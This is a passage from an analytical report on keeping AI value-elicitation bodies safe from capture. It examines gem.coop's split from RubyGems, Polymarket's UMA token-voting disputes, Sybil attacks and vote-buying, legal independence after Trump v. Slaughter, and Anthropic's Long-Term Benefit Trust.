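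The RubyGems exit started in October 2025, when six former maintainers of the service launched gem.coop, a server that at first only passed on gems from RubyGems.org. It opened a public test of direct publishing in February 2026 (gem.coop, 2026) and made the feature generally available in June (gem.coop, *namespaces released*, 2026). gem.coop also helps run a grant programme for Ruby programmers. Mike Perham, whose company Sidekiq had withdrawn its sponsorship from Ruby Central, paid for the first round of $100,000, which went to eight projects. In *Coming soon*, Perham (2026) promised another $100,000 and invited other companies to add $150,000. The money goes to the programmers, and gem.coop and volunteers run the programme without pay.

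The number of people who rely on gem.coop is unclear. Users can switch to it by changing one line in a settings file, because it copies everything published on RubyGems.org in real time. But the copying also makes gem.coop depend on RubyGems.org for most of what it offers. If RubyGems.org stopped the copying, gem.coop would keep the gems it had but miss new versions of any gem published only on RubyGems.org.

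Losing contributors hurt Ruby Central more than the new server, gem.coop, did. Arko, who is not impartial because he helped found gem.coop, counts nine of Ruby Central's ten open-source contributors as lost, including six of the seven people who operated RubyGems.org. But RubyGems.org kept running, and most Ruby users did not have to choose between it and gem.coop.

Both exits created new points of dependence. All of FAIR's identities rely on a directory run by one company, and if that directory failed or changed its terms, websites could no longer verify any plugin. gem.coop gets free bandwidth from Fastly, a company that delivers web content. Fastly also supports the mirror that FAIR uses and, according to gem.coop (2025), hosts RubyGems.org for free. There is no sign that Fastly has used this position. But a programmer who moves from RubyGems.org to gem.coop to avoid depending on one organization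 still depends on Fastly.

### What a departing survey team could take

Staff who left a captured organization that collects values could take its open code and data, but they would have nobody to survey unless the participants had agreed to hear from them. Splitting off is therefore harder than forking software, where a copied program runs as well as the original.

Even if they could invite everyone, those who accepted would be a skewed sample. Suppose a panel has 10,000 members, half of whom dislike the change that caused the split. If 40% of these and 20% of the others join the new body, it starts with 3,000 people, two-thirds of whom dislike the change. Statistical weighting can correct for age or region, but it could correct for this attitude only if the original body had measured it before the split. The new body's results would then differ from the old one's partly because of who had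 moved, and the captor could cite the difference as proof that the new body was biased.

Public recognition does not transfer easily either. Levada's team kept its reputation when it left VTsIOM but lost its clients. An unknown survey group would also need AI developers to pay attention to it, and a developer that preferred the captured body's findings could keep citing them. A split may even benefit the developer by letting it choose between two sets of findings about public opinion.

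FAIR's experience suggests that an organization should prepare for a split while nobody wants one. Its sign-up form could ask participants whether an independent holder may pass their details to a successor if the organization breaks listed commitments. Developers who promise to respond to its findings could make that promise to any organization that follows the published method, so the promise would still hold after a change of name. Another member of the federation could also repeat one of its surveys each year, using only published files and newly recruited participants. If the repeat failed because an essential step had never been written down, the members would find out before they needed to rely on those files.

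### A federation of national panels

In a hypothetical federation, nine countries each have a panel of 1,000 adults run by a local institute. Every institute asks the same 20 questions about how AI systems should behave, adds ten of its own, and publishes its data. Each has its own funders and recruits its own participants. A small shared office translates the questionnaire, checks that members follow the sampling rules, and calculates the combined results.

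Someone who wanted to change these results could do so most effectively by influencing the common questionnaire, not the panels. If a lab persuaded the drafting committee to ask whether chatbots should "respect users' choices" instead of whether they should "help users harm themselves", all nine institutes would collect misleading answers, even if each ran its survey honestly. The committee is a risk shared by all nine, like the single funder in the earlier calculation.

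A member can test for this by giving half of its participants the common wording and the other half a version the member wrote. With 500 people in each half, one institute can detect a gap of about 6 percentage points. If all nine test the same alternative, each half has 4,500 people, and they can detect a gap of about 2 points. The test can show that the wording matters, but not which wording is fairer. It also doesn't address subjects that the committee left out, though the ten local questions help with those.

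Shared suppliers are another weak point. The nine institutes might all hire the same company to find participants, or use the same AI model to translate and sort their answers. If that model comes from a lab whose products the survey covers, the lab could influence the results in every country at once. Using different suppliers costs more and makes the results somewhat harder to compare, which is a drawback for a shared survey.

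Weighting can also undo the protection that comes from having many members. If the federation weights countries by population and one country has 60% of the total, capturing that country's institute is enough to dominate the result. Equal weights avoid this but give a citizen of a small country far more influence than a citizen of a large one. The members should choose between the two weightings before they see any answers, and publish the results under both.

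A captor could also create new members instead of capturing existing ones. If the federation had eight honest institutes, nine newcomers loyal to the captor would form a majority, and founding small institutes may be cheaper than corrupting established ones. This is an institutional version of a *Sybil attack*, in which one person gains extra influence by posing as many. The federation could admit only one institute per country, or make newcomers wait several years for a vote. But these rules would also exclude honest rivals or delay their vote, including a group that had left a captured institute in the same country.

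That last case matters because national panels are poor substitutes for each other. If one country's government takes over its institute, the other eight can keep the worldwide average roughly right, but they cannot report what that country's people think. The relevant risk for those people is still 20%, not 2%. A second institute in the same country would help against a lab or a donor, but much less against the government, since the same officials could pressure both. A survey run from abroad might then be the only independent source left.

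## Blockchain voting

A government can pressure a survey institute through its director, office or bank account. Some blockchain networks have none of these, at least on paper. A *blockchain* is a list of records that many computers keep in identical copies. Each batch of records includes a fingerprint of the previous batch, so if someone changes an old entry, its batch no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one, and the other computers reject the altered copy. Many of these networks issue *tokens*, which people can buy and sell, and let the holders vote. In *token voting*, a voter's weight is proportional to the number of tokens they hold or have locked up to vote ("staked").

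### What a shared record can fix

An elicitation body could use a blockchain to prove that it had not changed its method after seeing the answers. Before the survey begins, it would compute a hash of the questionnaire, the sampling plan and the rule for combining answers. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters even a comma in the files. The body would record the hash on the blockchain, which dates it, and publish the files later. Anyone could then recompute the hash and check that it matches the recorded one. A funder could still ask for a different rule for combining answers after seeing the results, but the body could not hide the change. This costs very little and involves no tokens or voting. The participants' answers should stay off the blockchain, because nobody could delete them if a participant withdrew.

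Blockchains can also run smart contracts, programs that carry out their instructions automatically. A donor could deposit a year's funding in one, which would pay the body each time it published a survey. The donor could not then withhold a payment over an unwelcome result. But the program cannot check whether 1,000 real people answered the questions or whether the interviewers followed their instructions. Someone has to supply that information and would therefore control the payments.

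A blockchain can also make participation open, since anyone who holds the tokens can vote without a committee's permission. It can keep a permanent, dated record of questions and answers, but it does not make a slanted question fairer or a participant's answers to an interviewer more honest.

### How UMA settles a question

Oracles are services that supply outside facts to blockchain programs. One of them, UMA, is a useful precedent for elicitation because it pays people for their judgments. Its best-known user is Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as elections and wars. Polymarket adopted UMA in 2022, according to *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). When an event is over, somebody has to decide which side won.

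UMA's *FAQs* and UMA's *DVM 2.0* describe the procedure:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, usually between two hours and two days, the answer stands and the proposer collects a reward.
2. Anyone who thinks the answer is wrong can post a bond and challenge it. On Polymarket, a second challenge sends the question to a vote.
3. People who have staked UMA tokens vote in secret for 24 hours, then reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer wins if holders of 65% of all staked tokens agree on it and at least 5 million tokens take part. Otherwise the question moves to another round, and after four such moves voters can delete it.
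4. Voters who chose another answer, or missed the vote, lose 0.1% of their stake. The winners share that money in proportion to their own stakes.

Voters also earn between 16% and 21% a year for staking, however they vote. The fourth step penalizes votes that didn't match the winning answer. UMA calls this voting incorrectly, though it has no other test of whether a vote was correct.

Votes are rare. Polymarket told Barron's for its investigation *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) that only 0.21% of its markets had needed one in the past year. Many of these votes are easy to decide. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of the challenges in its data arose because someone had proposed an answer too early.

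### A reward for guessing the majority

Suppose a voter has staked 10,000 tokens and expects whichever side wins to have 70% of the stake. The voter would lose 10 tokens by voting with the minority and gain 10,000 × 0.001 × 30/70, or about 4.3 tokens, by voting with the majority.

| | Yes wins | No wins |
|---|---|---|
| Vote Yes | +4.3 tokens | −10 tokens |
| Vote No | −10 tokens | +4.3 tokens |

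The voter has read the evidence and is 90% sure that the true answer is No. But a large holder has announced support for Yes, so the voter thinks Yes has an 80% chance of winning. Voting No would then lose the voter 7.1 tokens on average, while voting Yes would gain 1.4. The voter's 90% confidence in No doesn't affect either figure. With these payoffs, the voter always does better on average by voting for whichever answer has more than an even chance of winning.

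The system still works when the truth is obvious, since each voter can expect the others to see it too. Economists call an answer that people converge on without communicating a Schelling point. UMA relies on Schelling points and keeps votes secret so that voters can't copy each other. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, points out that voters may still be afraid to vote for the truth if large holders visibly back a wrong answer.

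Secrecy doesn't stop people from announcing their votes. In March 2026 Polymarket had a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping that month. Devor reports that the odds of Yes rose to 96.5% with no fresh news of a conversation, apparently because someone with about 10% of the voting power had announced a Yes vote on the voters' chat server. Polymarket then published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched and No won, evidently more because of Polymarket's statement than because of any new evidence about the phone call.

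UMA penalizes token holders who vote with the minority, except when they vote on how to run UMA itself. UMA says this exception lets people vote their "personal opinions". The same reasoning applies to an elicitation body. If a survey fined participants for disagreeing with the majority, many of them would report what they expected others to say, and minority views would seem rarer than they are.

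### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, a Polymarket market with about $7 million in trading volume asked whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's minerals deal before April. Someone proposed resolving the market as Yes, although no agreement had been reached. Others challenged the proposal, but the token holders voted for Yes.

CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market* cites a report that one holder used three wallets to cast 5 million tokens, about 25% of the votes. A wallet is a blockchain account, and one person can have many. Coinlive reports only about 1.3 million tokens for this holder. It may have counted one wallet instead of three, but neither source confirms this.

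A quarter of the votes was not enough to win alone. Other voters would have had to supply at least another quarter under simple majority rule, or at least 40% under today's 65% threshold. UMA raised the threshold at some point, so it may have been lower then. The other voters may have misread the market's rules, or they may have voted for what looked like the winning side, as the penalty encourages them to do.

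Coinlive also reports that nobody made a significant profit from the vote, which counts against the simplest explanation, that a large holder bought Yes cheaply and then voted for it to make money. Polymarket acknowledged that the outcome contradicted its own clarification but refused to refund those who had correctly bet on No because "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. On another occasion, Polymarket did refund traders after a vote it considered wrong. Users therefore had no right of appeal, and refunds depended on the company's discretion, which the voting was supposed to replace.

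### Nine wallets

*Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, a 2026 Bloomberg analysis by Nicole and Pogkas, found that nine wallets had cast roughly half of all the UMA tokens voted on Polymarket disputes over three years. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* quotes the further finding that the nine "have essentially always voted together and for the winning position". Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports, from the same analysis, that UMA votes settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume in April 2026, up from 79 contracts six months earlier.

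The nine wallets may vote together because they collude, or because most of the questions are easy and honest voters agree on them. Their size partly explains why they always win. If they hold half of the stake and vote as a bloc, the other voters can't reach the 65% an answer needs to win. The voting records therefore can't be used to tell whether the nine are excellent judges or are just too large to lose. Outsiders also don't know whether the nine wallets belong to nine different people.

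According to Chepkova, the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that about one dispute in five had at least one voter with money on the outcome. Barron's found far more overlap in a random sample of 50 disputes. In 36 of them (72%), voters had active bets on the question, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. The margin of error on the 72% is about 12 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference from the Journal's one in five. The two newspapers probably matched wallets to accounts differently or looked at different periods.

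A person who sincerely believes the answer is No may well bet on No and then vote for it, so the match does not prove that anyone voted dishonestly. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. A prominent voter who admitted to betting on such disputes defended the practice to the Journal, saying the alternative to conflicted traders was "morons with no conflict of interest". This defense has some merit, because people who follow an obscure question closely often have a stake in it. AI researchers who judge AI models have the same problem.

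Polymarket's other defence is weaker because the penalty it relies on is small. The company told Barron's that the penalty gives voters a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever bets they hold. Someone with a million tokens, worth about $510,000 in May 2026, would lose 1,000 tokens, or $510, for voting in the minority, so a bet of a few thousand dollars would easily outweigh the penalty.

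In August 2025 a whitelist of about 37 addresses took over the first step, proposing answers for Polymarket. The list evidently grew, since *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) counted 87 proposing addresses in one large group of markets that September. Five of them made 85% of the proposals, and in November five made 71%. More than 99.7% of first proposals matched the final result, but an unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the final result. The whitelist probably reduced careless early proposals, but it did not change the voting.

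People can also hold informal power that token counts don't measure. In April 2026 the developer Covenant AI left Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays tokens for work on AI, in a dispute over how much control the network's founder had. The founder denied the accusation.

### The price of a verdict

Buying control of a token vote pays if

$$C - R < V$$

where *C* is the cost of acquiring enough votes to win, *R* is what the buyer can get for the tokens afterwards, and *V* is what the outcome is worth to the buyer.

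In May 2026 a UMA token cost $0.51 and all of them together were worth about $46 million, which implies about 90 million tokens. UMA states that an attacker would need 65% of all tokens, which would cost about $30 million at that price. But its voting rule requires only 65% of *staked* tokens. If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes in the Ukraine market, about 20 million tokens voted. If the same number are staked now, a newcomer would have to buy and stake about 37 million more to hold 65% of the enlarged total, at a cost of $19 million. Buying out existing stakers would take only 13 million tokens, or less than $7 million. Both figures are too low, because purchases on this scale would drive up the price.

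Preventing a verdict would cost less, about $5.5 million. A newcomer who bought about 11 million tokens would hold just over 35% of the stake, enough to stop any answer from reaching 65%. After four failed rounds, voters could delete the question.

An attacker's gains can be much larger. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) reports that a dispute held up a market on a peace deal with Iran in June 2026. The $345 million is probably trading volume, which counts the same money each time it changes hands, so an attacker could not have won that much. Liu and colleagues instead estimate the possible gain from the bets still open, and require the stake needed to control a vote to be at least as large as that gain.

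UMA's main answer to these problems is *R*. Staked tokens stay locked for a week, so if their holders corrupted a result, the price would crash before they could sell. The Ukraine vote gives this argument little support, since Polymarket kept using UMA and the number of disputes rose. UMA's total value did fall from about $124 million at the time of the vote to $46 million in May 2026, but many things affect a token's price.

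The argument is even weaker for values. Suppose an elicitation body lets token holders decide which chatbot best reflects the public's values, and its tokens cost as much as UMA's. An AI company buys control for $19 million, wins the verdict and sells the tokens for $14 million. It profits if the verdict earns it more than $5 million, perhaps through one large government contract. Anyone could check that no deal existed in the Ukraine market, but nobody could use a fact like that to show that a verdict about values was false. The token price might therefore hardly fall, and the company would recover more of its money. It could also keep the tokens and vote on the next question.

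Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of those who voted incorrectly and compensate their victims. In simulations on past Polymarket data, 99% of the markets that the system accepted needed rewards of no more than about $120 to attract enough voters, under mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking the evidence. The design depends on the reviewer being able to recognize a wrong answer. A reviewer of value judgments could check only whether the vote followed the rules, and would be another person to influence for anyone trying to capture the organization.

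### Large holders in 570 organizations

*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* (Han, Lee and Li, 2026) examines token voting beyond the single case of UMA, in decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs). These groups have no central management and make decisions by token vote, which they carry out through smart contracts.

Their model has one large holder, the "whale", and many small ones, the users. The whale can propose something that benefits only itself and reduces the value of the network. To pass the proposal, it must buy enough tokens to win, and each purchase pushes up the price. It also loses money on the tokens it already owns when the network loses value. A whale that starts with more tokens needs to buy fewer, so the model predicts slower growth where ownership is concentrated. It predicts less damage where tokens are hard to buy quickly, and where voters must lock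 them up for a long time.

They tested these predictions on 570 DAOs, using weekly data from July 2020 to September 2024. They measured concentration by summing the squares of the voters' shares, which gives 1 for a single voter and 0.1 for ten equal ones. Growth was the weekly change in the money users had deposited. When concentration was one standard deviation higher, growth the following week was 3.9 percentage points lower. Results were worst with mid-sized whales, who held enough to win votes cheaply but not enough to suffer most of the loss themselves. DAOs that gave more votes or better returns to people who locked up their tokens grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week than those that did not.

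These are mostly correlations, and organizations that adopt lock-ups may be better run in other ways. Han and colleagues partly address this by comparing similar DAOs, which gave an even larger gap of 8.4 to 9.0 points, and by predicting concentration from token giveaways. Deposits are also an imperfect measure of good decisions, since people may put money into a badly governed network that pays high interest.

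The lock-up finding probably does not carry over to elicitation. A lock-up discourages a whale who wants to win one vote and then sell. But an AI company or a ministry that wanted lasting influence over a survey's questions would willingly lock up its tokens for years, and the schemes in the study would give it extra votes for doing so. The model also assumes that the whale cares about the value of its tokens, while a large AI company could lose its whole $19 million with little effect on its finances.

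### One person, one vote

A network could remedy this by counting people instead of tokens, but giving each account one vote would expose it to Sybil attacks, because one person can open a thousand blockchain accounts in an afternoon. Token voting avoids this problem because a person with 100 tokens has 100 votes, whether the tokens are in one account or a hundred.

Quadratic voting is an attempt to measure how strongly people feel. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and *n* votes on one question cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs one credit, but ten cost 100, so people have a reason to spread their credits over the questions they care about and save large purchases for the ones that matter most to them. This makes it expensive for one person to dominate a question, as long as the person can't pretend to be several. Someone who controls 100 credits can do much better by dividing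 them:

| Identities | Credits each | Votes each | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 100 |

*k* identities that share *B* credits can cast √(*kB*) votes, so quadrupling the number of identities doubles the votes without any extra credits. In practice the attack is worse, because each new identity would normally receive its own credits. A hundred identities with 100 credits each could cast 1,000 votes.

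A public record also makes vote-buying easier. A voter in a secret ballot can take a bribe and still vote as they like, but on a blockchain that eventually reveals each account's vote, as UMA's does, the buyer can check the vote before paying. At $20 each, 1,000 votes would cost a company $20,000, far less than it would cost to control UMA. Some newer designs use cryptography to hide individual votes while proving that the total is correct, but somebody still has to establish that each vote comes from a different person.

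### Who decides who counts as a person

*Proof of personhood* is a way of showing that an account belongs to a real person who has no other account, ideally without revealing who that person is. It can rely on government documents, a scan of part of the body, or existing members vouching for new ones.

Each method gives somebody control over the list of voters. Identity documents give it to the state, which can refuse papers to a minority or print extra ones for its own agents. Vouching gives it to existing members, who can keep out people they disagree with. Body scans give it to a company. The best-known example is World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman co-founded both World and OpenAI. Nothing suggests that anyone has used World to favour OpenAI, but an elicitation body that relied on it to decide who may judge OpenAI's models would have a conflict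 of interest in its recruitment.

The power to issue credentials is also hard to supervise. If 10,000 real people vote and the issuer secretly creates another 10,000 identities, it controls half the votes, and the blockchain will record all 20,000. Publishing the names would make fakes easier to find, but it would expose the participants to pressure from governments and employers.

Random selection makes fake identities much less useful. Suppose a body draws 1,000 participants at random from a register of 200 million adults that contains 10,000 false names. On average, the false names will fill 0.05 places in the sample. Random selection also avoids the tendency of open votes to attract enthusiasts and people with something to gain. It does require a good register, and the body will usually depend on a government or a survey company for one. A blockchain could help with the draw, for instance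 by fixing the list in advance and taking the random numbers from a public source that nobody can predict, so that outsiders could check that the organizers had not picked their favourites.

### Governments and open networks

A government that dislikes a blockchain vote can't edit the result, but it can act against the people and companies voters depend on. Voters reach the network through websites, buy tokens on exchanges and rely on programmers to fix the software, and a government can identify and find most of the people who do this work. It could also forbid its citizens to take part. The network would keep running without them, but a survey of that country would lose its participants.

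Law has shaped who judges Polymarket's disputes. Chepkova writes that leaving disputes to outside token holders strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralized offshore system, outside the jurisdiction of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission. Polymarket's rival Kalshi is registered with the commission and settles its own disputes. Polymarket has since opened a separate platform for the United States, and a spokesperson told Barron's that it does not use UMA.

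A government could also buy tokens and vote anonymously, and $19 million is a small sum for a state. The Russian government had to install a new board to take control of VTsIOM in 2003, and the press reported it within weeks. If a state instead bought voting tokens in a survey body through a few dozen wallets, the blockchain would permanently and publicly record every vote, but nobody would know who had cast them.

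## Legal guarantees of independence

A state can buy voting tokens anonymously. In an ordinary institution, the people in charge are identifiable, and anyone who wants to replace or silence them has to overcome their legal protections. These protections differ in whom they bind and in who can sue over a violation.

| Legal tool | Whom it binds | Who can usually enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, staggered terms | Whoever appoints the directors | A director who loses a seat early |
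| Removal only for cause | Whoever can dismiss the directors | The dismissed director |
| Purpose clause | Directors or trustees | A public official for a charity, otherwise the people named in the founding document |
| Independence by statute | Ministers and agencies, until the legislature changes the law | The body or its officers |
| Constitutional protection of speech | Governments, not companies | People whose speech a government has punished |
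| Choice of country | Officials and courts elsewhere, to a limited extent | The courts of the chosen country |

The public and survey participants seldom have a right to sue to enforce a guarantee of independence. If a ministry forces out the director of a survey institute, the director may prefer a quiet settlement to a lawsuit, and then nobody enforces the guarantee.

### Terms and renewals

Suppose an elicitation body has five directors with five-year terms, and one seat opens each year. A new government that appoints the directors would need at least two years to fill three seats and control the board. If all five terms ended together, it could fill every seat at once.

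Staggered terms do little to protect a director who wants a second term. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, studied the heads of regulatory agencies in western Europe and found few dismissals. Most heads in trouble resigned first. By far the most common kind of political departure was a government declining to reappoint someone. In Portugal, for example, the head of the competition authority lost the post after clashing with ministers over action against former state-owned utilities.

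A single seven-year term protects a director's independence better than a five-year term that the appointer can renew. But it also forces out good directors, and a director who must leave will be looking for another job, possibly at an AI lab.

### Rules on paper and conduct in office

*Formal independence* is the freedom the rules give an organization, and *actual independence* is the freedom it has in practice. Hanretty and Koop measured both for 87 agencies in 17 countries, in fields such as competition, energy and food safety.

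For formal independence, they scored each agency's legal provisions, including the length of terms, the grounds for dismissal and control of the budget. The scoring method comes from Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, which used data on 175 agencies worldwide. For actual independence, they relied on the careers of 321 chief executives, since political interference is hard to observe directly. They combined two signs of it:

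- how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, which happened after 9% of changes in the average agency;
- how quickly chief executives turned over, with an average rate that corresponds to a tenure of about five years.

The raw correlation between formal and actual independence was only 0.03. After Hanretty and Koop adjusted for the rule of law and for the number of parties whose consent a government needs to act, an increase of one standard deviation in formal independence was associated with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, or a quarter of a standard deviation. This suggests that countries with weaker courts or less constrained governments tended to write stronger guarantees, which hid the benefit in the raw correlation.

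The rule of law mattered more than twice as much. An increase of one standard deviation, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with a rise of about 0.5. Greece would have needed both a rule of law as strong as Norway's and one of the strongest statutes in the sample to make its financial regulator as independent as Germany's.

The modest effect of formal independence is uncertain. When Hanretty and Koop counted replacements within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, the effect narrowly missed the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. A chief executive may also stay in office for a long time by being obedient. Hanretty and Koop examined the 26 who had served for at least 12 years and found no sign of subservience, but obedience could still explain why some with shorter terms kept their jobs. Their measure also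 covers only independence from politicians, and an agency that ignores ministers may still listen closely to the industry it regulates.

Jordana and Rosas, who studied banking regulators in 81 countries, likewise found that the benefits of independence depend largely on a country's politics. A well-written charter would probably give an elicitation body some protection, but less under the governments that pose the greatest threat to it.

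In Hanretty and Koop's scoring, an agency's source of funds was almost unrelated to its other guarantees of independence. An institute whose director cannot legally be dismissed can still depend on an annual government grant.

### Removal for cause after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 90 years, the best-known legal protection for American officials was a rule that the president could remove them only for a stated cause. Congress gave this protection to the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), who serve seven-year terms. The permitted causes were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

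President Franklin Roosevelt ignored this rule when he fired William Humphrey, an FTC commissioner who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and the executor of his estate sued for the unpaid salary. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld the rule and decided for the estate in *Humphrey's Executor*, reasoning that the FTC helped Congress and the courts and held no executive power.

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of the three grounds. The previous chair had already resigned, as is customary, so Republicans needed only one more confirmed appointment for a three-to-two majority. The firings removed the commission's dissenters but weren't necessary to win control of it.

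Slaughter won in the trial court, but the US Supreme Court ruled against her in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) on 29 June. The vote was six to three, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). The majority reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues on behalf of the United States. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, the majority concluded, the president must be free to dismiss the people who use it. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

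The ruling leaves some room for an independent official body that collects people's values. The US Supreme Court recognized that Congress can create offices without executive power, and cited an earlier case that set apart powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A federal institute that only surveyed the public and reported to Congress might therefore keep its protection from dismissal by the president. It would almost certainly lose that protection if it could also license AI models or fine developers.

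Even the weaker body would answer to politicians. The majority argued that insulating an agency from the president often makes it more subservient to Congress. If a survey institute reported to a congressional committee, the committee's members might try to influence its questions.

The ruling's reach is still uncertain. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of its language is exceptionally broad and could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. That would include statisticians and survey staff inside ordinary departments. The Court expressly declined to decide whether the ruling applies to the Federal Reserve and certain specialized courts. The decision rests on the powers of the US president, so it does not govern state agencies, private nonprofits or other countries.

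An independent body that loses its legal protection can be more dangerous than if it had never existed. When the Court strikes down a limit on the president's power to remove officials, it usually leaves the rest of the law in place. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, asked whether Congress would have given these agencies so much power had it known that presidents would control them. Suppose a law created an independent commission on AI values and required developers to answer its findings. If a court struck down only the commissioners' protection from removal, the president would control a body with legal powers and a reputation for independence. To prevent this, the legislature could provide that the commission's powers end if that protection is struck down. But anyone who wanted to abolish the commission would then have a good reason to challenge the protection in court.

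A companion case shows why "cause" needs a procedure as well as a definition. Trump had fired a Federal Reserve governor, citing cause, and the Court declined to suspend an order that put her back in office. According to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, the administration was at fault for not letting her argue her case. The bylaws of an elicitation body could list the grounds for removal and require written charges, a hearing, and a decision by someone other than the accuser. The grounds should not include "loss of confidence", because any unwelcome survey could cause it.

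### The weak clause in Anthropic's trust

Private organizations can write whatever guarantees their founders will accept. For example, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the company's directors, a right few outsiders have at an AI company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who hold a special class of stock but have no financial interest in the company. They are supposed to balance the interests of the public and the stockholders.

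In July 2026, Yoshino and Lemos complained that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders have poorly understood powers to override it. Anthropic's securities filing of 26 October, made before it sold shares to the public, and other documents from that month allow a partial check of these complaints.

The complaint about short terms is accurate, but the trustees elect their own successors, so a trustee who annoys Anthropic's management does not need its approval to serve another year. Anthropic still has some influence, because the trustees consult it about new members. The greater danger is to a lone dissenter, whom the other trustees could drop within a year without giving a reason.

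A supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can act as a failsafe against the trustees, as the trust's own lawyers confirmed in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They did not make clear how large a supermajority it takes. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) examined the company's certificate of incorporation before the filing and found no way for shareholders to overrule the trust. The power must therefore sit in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished in early October.

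*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. If that share counts towards a vote to override the trust, outside investors cannot abolish the trust without the founders. The founders could not abolish it alone either. If the threshold were 75%, for instance, they would need about half of the remaining votes.

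*Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of TechCrunch's report on the filing, explains how Anthropic fills the seven seats on its board.

| Seats | Who chooses | Limit on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The founders, if a majority of them agree | Without a majority, their votes follow those of ordinary shareholders |
| Three | The trust | No employee vote |
| One "designated" seat | The trust | A board committee can reject the choice and send it to a vote of employees |

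The trust therefore has an undisputed right to only three seats, the same number as the founders. The designated director can decide any question on which the two groups disagree. If the trustees try to remove that director without alleging misconduct, the committee can put the removal to an employee vote as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This is slightly overstated, because the employees vote only on the designated director's seat, although that seat is the most important one.

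Vacancies are another weakness. One of the trust's four board seats was empty in October, which left the board evenly split between three trust directors and three others. Under the certificate that loops examined, the chief executive could break a tie. A trust that is slow to fill a seat can therefore lose its majority even if no one uses an override.

The trust's most basic problem as a model for protecting the public is who can enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's lawyers as saying that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough. If the trustees neglected the public's interests, the people with the clearest right to complain would be investors, whose financial influence the trust is meant to restrain.

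None of this shows that the trust is a sham. Its directors hold real seats, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects the board from investors' lawsuits when it puts safety ahead of profit. But outsiders have little evidence of how the trustees behave when they disagree with the company. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues argue in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that a power to stop something is only "a claim" until somebody has used or tested it. The trustees could meet part of that standard by publishing how often they have rejected a candidate the company preferred, even if the number is zero.

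The exercise suggests that a reader of an elicitation body's charter should first check who can amend it, then who breaks ties and fills empty seats, and only then the clause that promises independence.

### Threats through a third party

Constitutional protection of speech is the strongest legal tool against a government, because a legislature cannot repeal it by ordinary vote. In the United States, the First Amendment covers the publication of a survey. It does not restrain companies, so a lab can cut off a critic's access to its models without violating it. An organization that collects human values needs a contract to protect itself against a lab.

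Officials who want to silence an organization might act through a company it relies on rather than directly. Suppose an official phones the company that recruits a survey group's participants and calls the group's work irresponsible. The company, which also has government contracts, drops the group a week later. American officials may criticize a survey and urge others to ignore it, but they may not use threats to make a company punish someone else for speaking.

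The group would have to show that the call was a threat and not just an opinion. A court would consider the official's power over the company, the wording of the call and any mention of consequences. The group would also have to prove that the call caused the company's decision. The company might say that the group paid late or that the work was unprofitable, and it has good reason not to testify against an official who can still cancel its contracts. To get an order against future interference, the group would also have to show that the interference is likely to happen again.

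A court may also decline to hear a case for reasons unrelated to its merits, as happened to Imran Ahmed's suit over the threat of deportation. The body can improve its chances by logging every contact with officials. It can also require its suppliers, by contract, to tell it when a government asks about its work, because a breach of contract is easier to prove than coercion.

### Official certificates of independence

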